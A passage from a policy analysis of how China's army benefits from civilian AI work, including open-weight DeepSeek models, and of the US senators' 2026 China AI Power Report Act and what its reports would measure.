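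At the end of 2025, the Pentagon was planning to add xAI's models to GenAI.mil alongside Google's. Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in early 2026 because it would not drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic nevertheless set a new capability record in November with Claude Fable 5.2.

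OpenAI's history is further evidence that a developer can reach the frontier without military contracts. It released GPT-4, the leading model of its time, in March 2023, when its rules still banned military use. It dropped the general ban in January 2024 and won its $200 million agreement in 2025. The Pentagon chose these companies because they already had frontier models. A contract between the PLA and DeepSeek would likewise be evidence that the army valued DeepSeek's models, but would not show that the army had made them possible.

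### How civilian progress reaches the army without a contract

When a developer releases open weights, a military unit or its contractor can benefit from research that investors and civilian customers paid for. The army has to pay only for servers and for adapting the model.

The Beijing company GoLaxy, for example, used a system based on a DeepSeek model to build psychological profiles and run influence campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan, according to leaked internal documents that Remler describes. Its clients included PLA Unit 61716, which is responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan. Remler gives no evidence that DeepSeek took part. A lag of several months may matter little for such campaigns, because older models already write fluent posts in large numbers.

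Research can reach the army in other ways. The Pentagon's annual report lists conferences, research funds, state laboratories and industrial parks through which the PLA learns about private companies' work. Chinese rules from 2021 also require companies to report software flaws to the government before making them public. If a developer's model finds a new flaw, the state can learn of it early even if the company has never worked for the army.

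Blocking contracts between Chinese developers and the PLA would therefore not stop the army from using the developers' open models. The army would lose more if the developers kept their best models closed.

### The proposed China AI Power Report Act

US senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 7 August 2026 that would have the government assess Chinese AI regularly (AIP, *China AI Power Report Act of 2026*, 2026). A House bill, the *China AI Power Report Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), had proposed a similar annual report in November 2025.

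The U.S. Senate's *China AI Power Report Act* would require the secretaries of commerce and state to send Congress a report within 180 days of the bill becoming law, and then one a year for three years. The reports would cover the following subjects, among others.

| Subject | What the report would measure |
|---|---|
| Models | Size, training compute and test results; abilities in cyber attack, biology and AI research, compared with the best American models |
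| Computing power | China's total capacity, with details for its five most capable organisations; chips rented abroad or smuggled |
| Chip production | Chips made in the past year and expected in the next; the factories that make them |
| Funding | State investment and subsidies; foreign investment; which organisations received the money |
| Military use | How, and how much, the PLA uses each of the most important models |

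The bill would cover what each model can do and how that compares with American models. Its main weakness is that a Chinese developer can release several models in a year, so the test results could be out of date soon after publication. Remler proposes that the Commerce Department publish an assessment within 72 hours of each major release, which would suit models better. Annual reports are more suitable for chip production, funding and military adoption, which change more slowly.

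The Commerce Department would also help judge whether export controls work, even though it runs them. The bill does not explicitly require the report to identify who supplied the PLA's models or what the army paid, so the report could describe widespread use of DeepSeek's models without establishing whether the company took part.

The report would have to be unclassified, but it could have a classified annex. The bill requires the public part to cover only a few topics, including chip production and the spread of Chinese AI abroad. Military use is not one of them, so the government could put everything it knows about the PLA's models in the annex.
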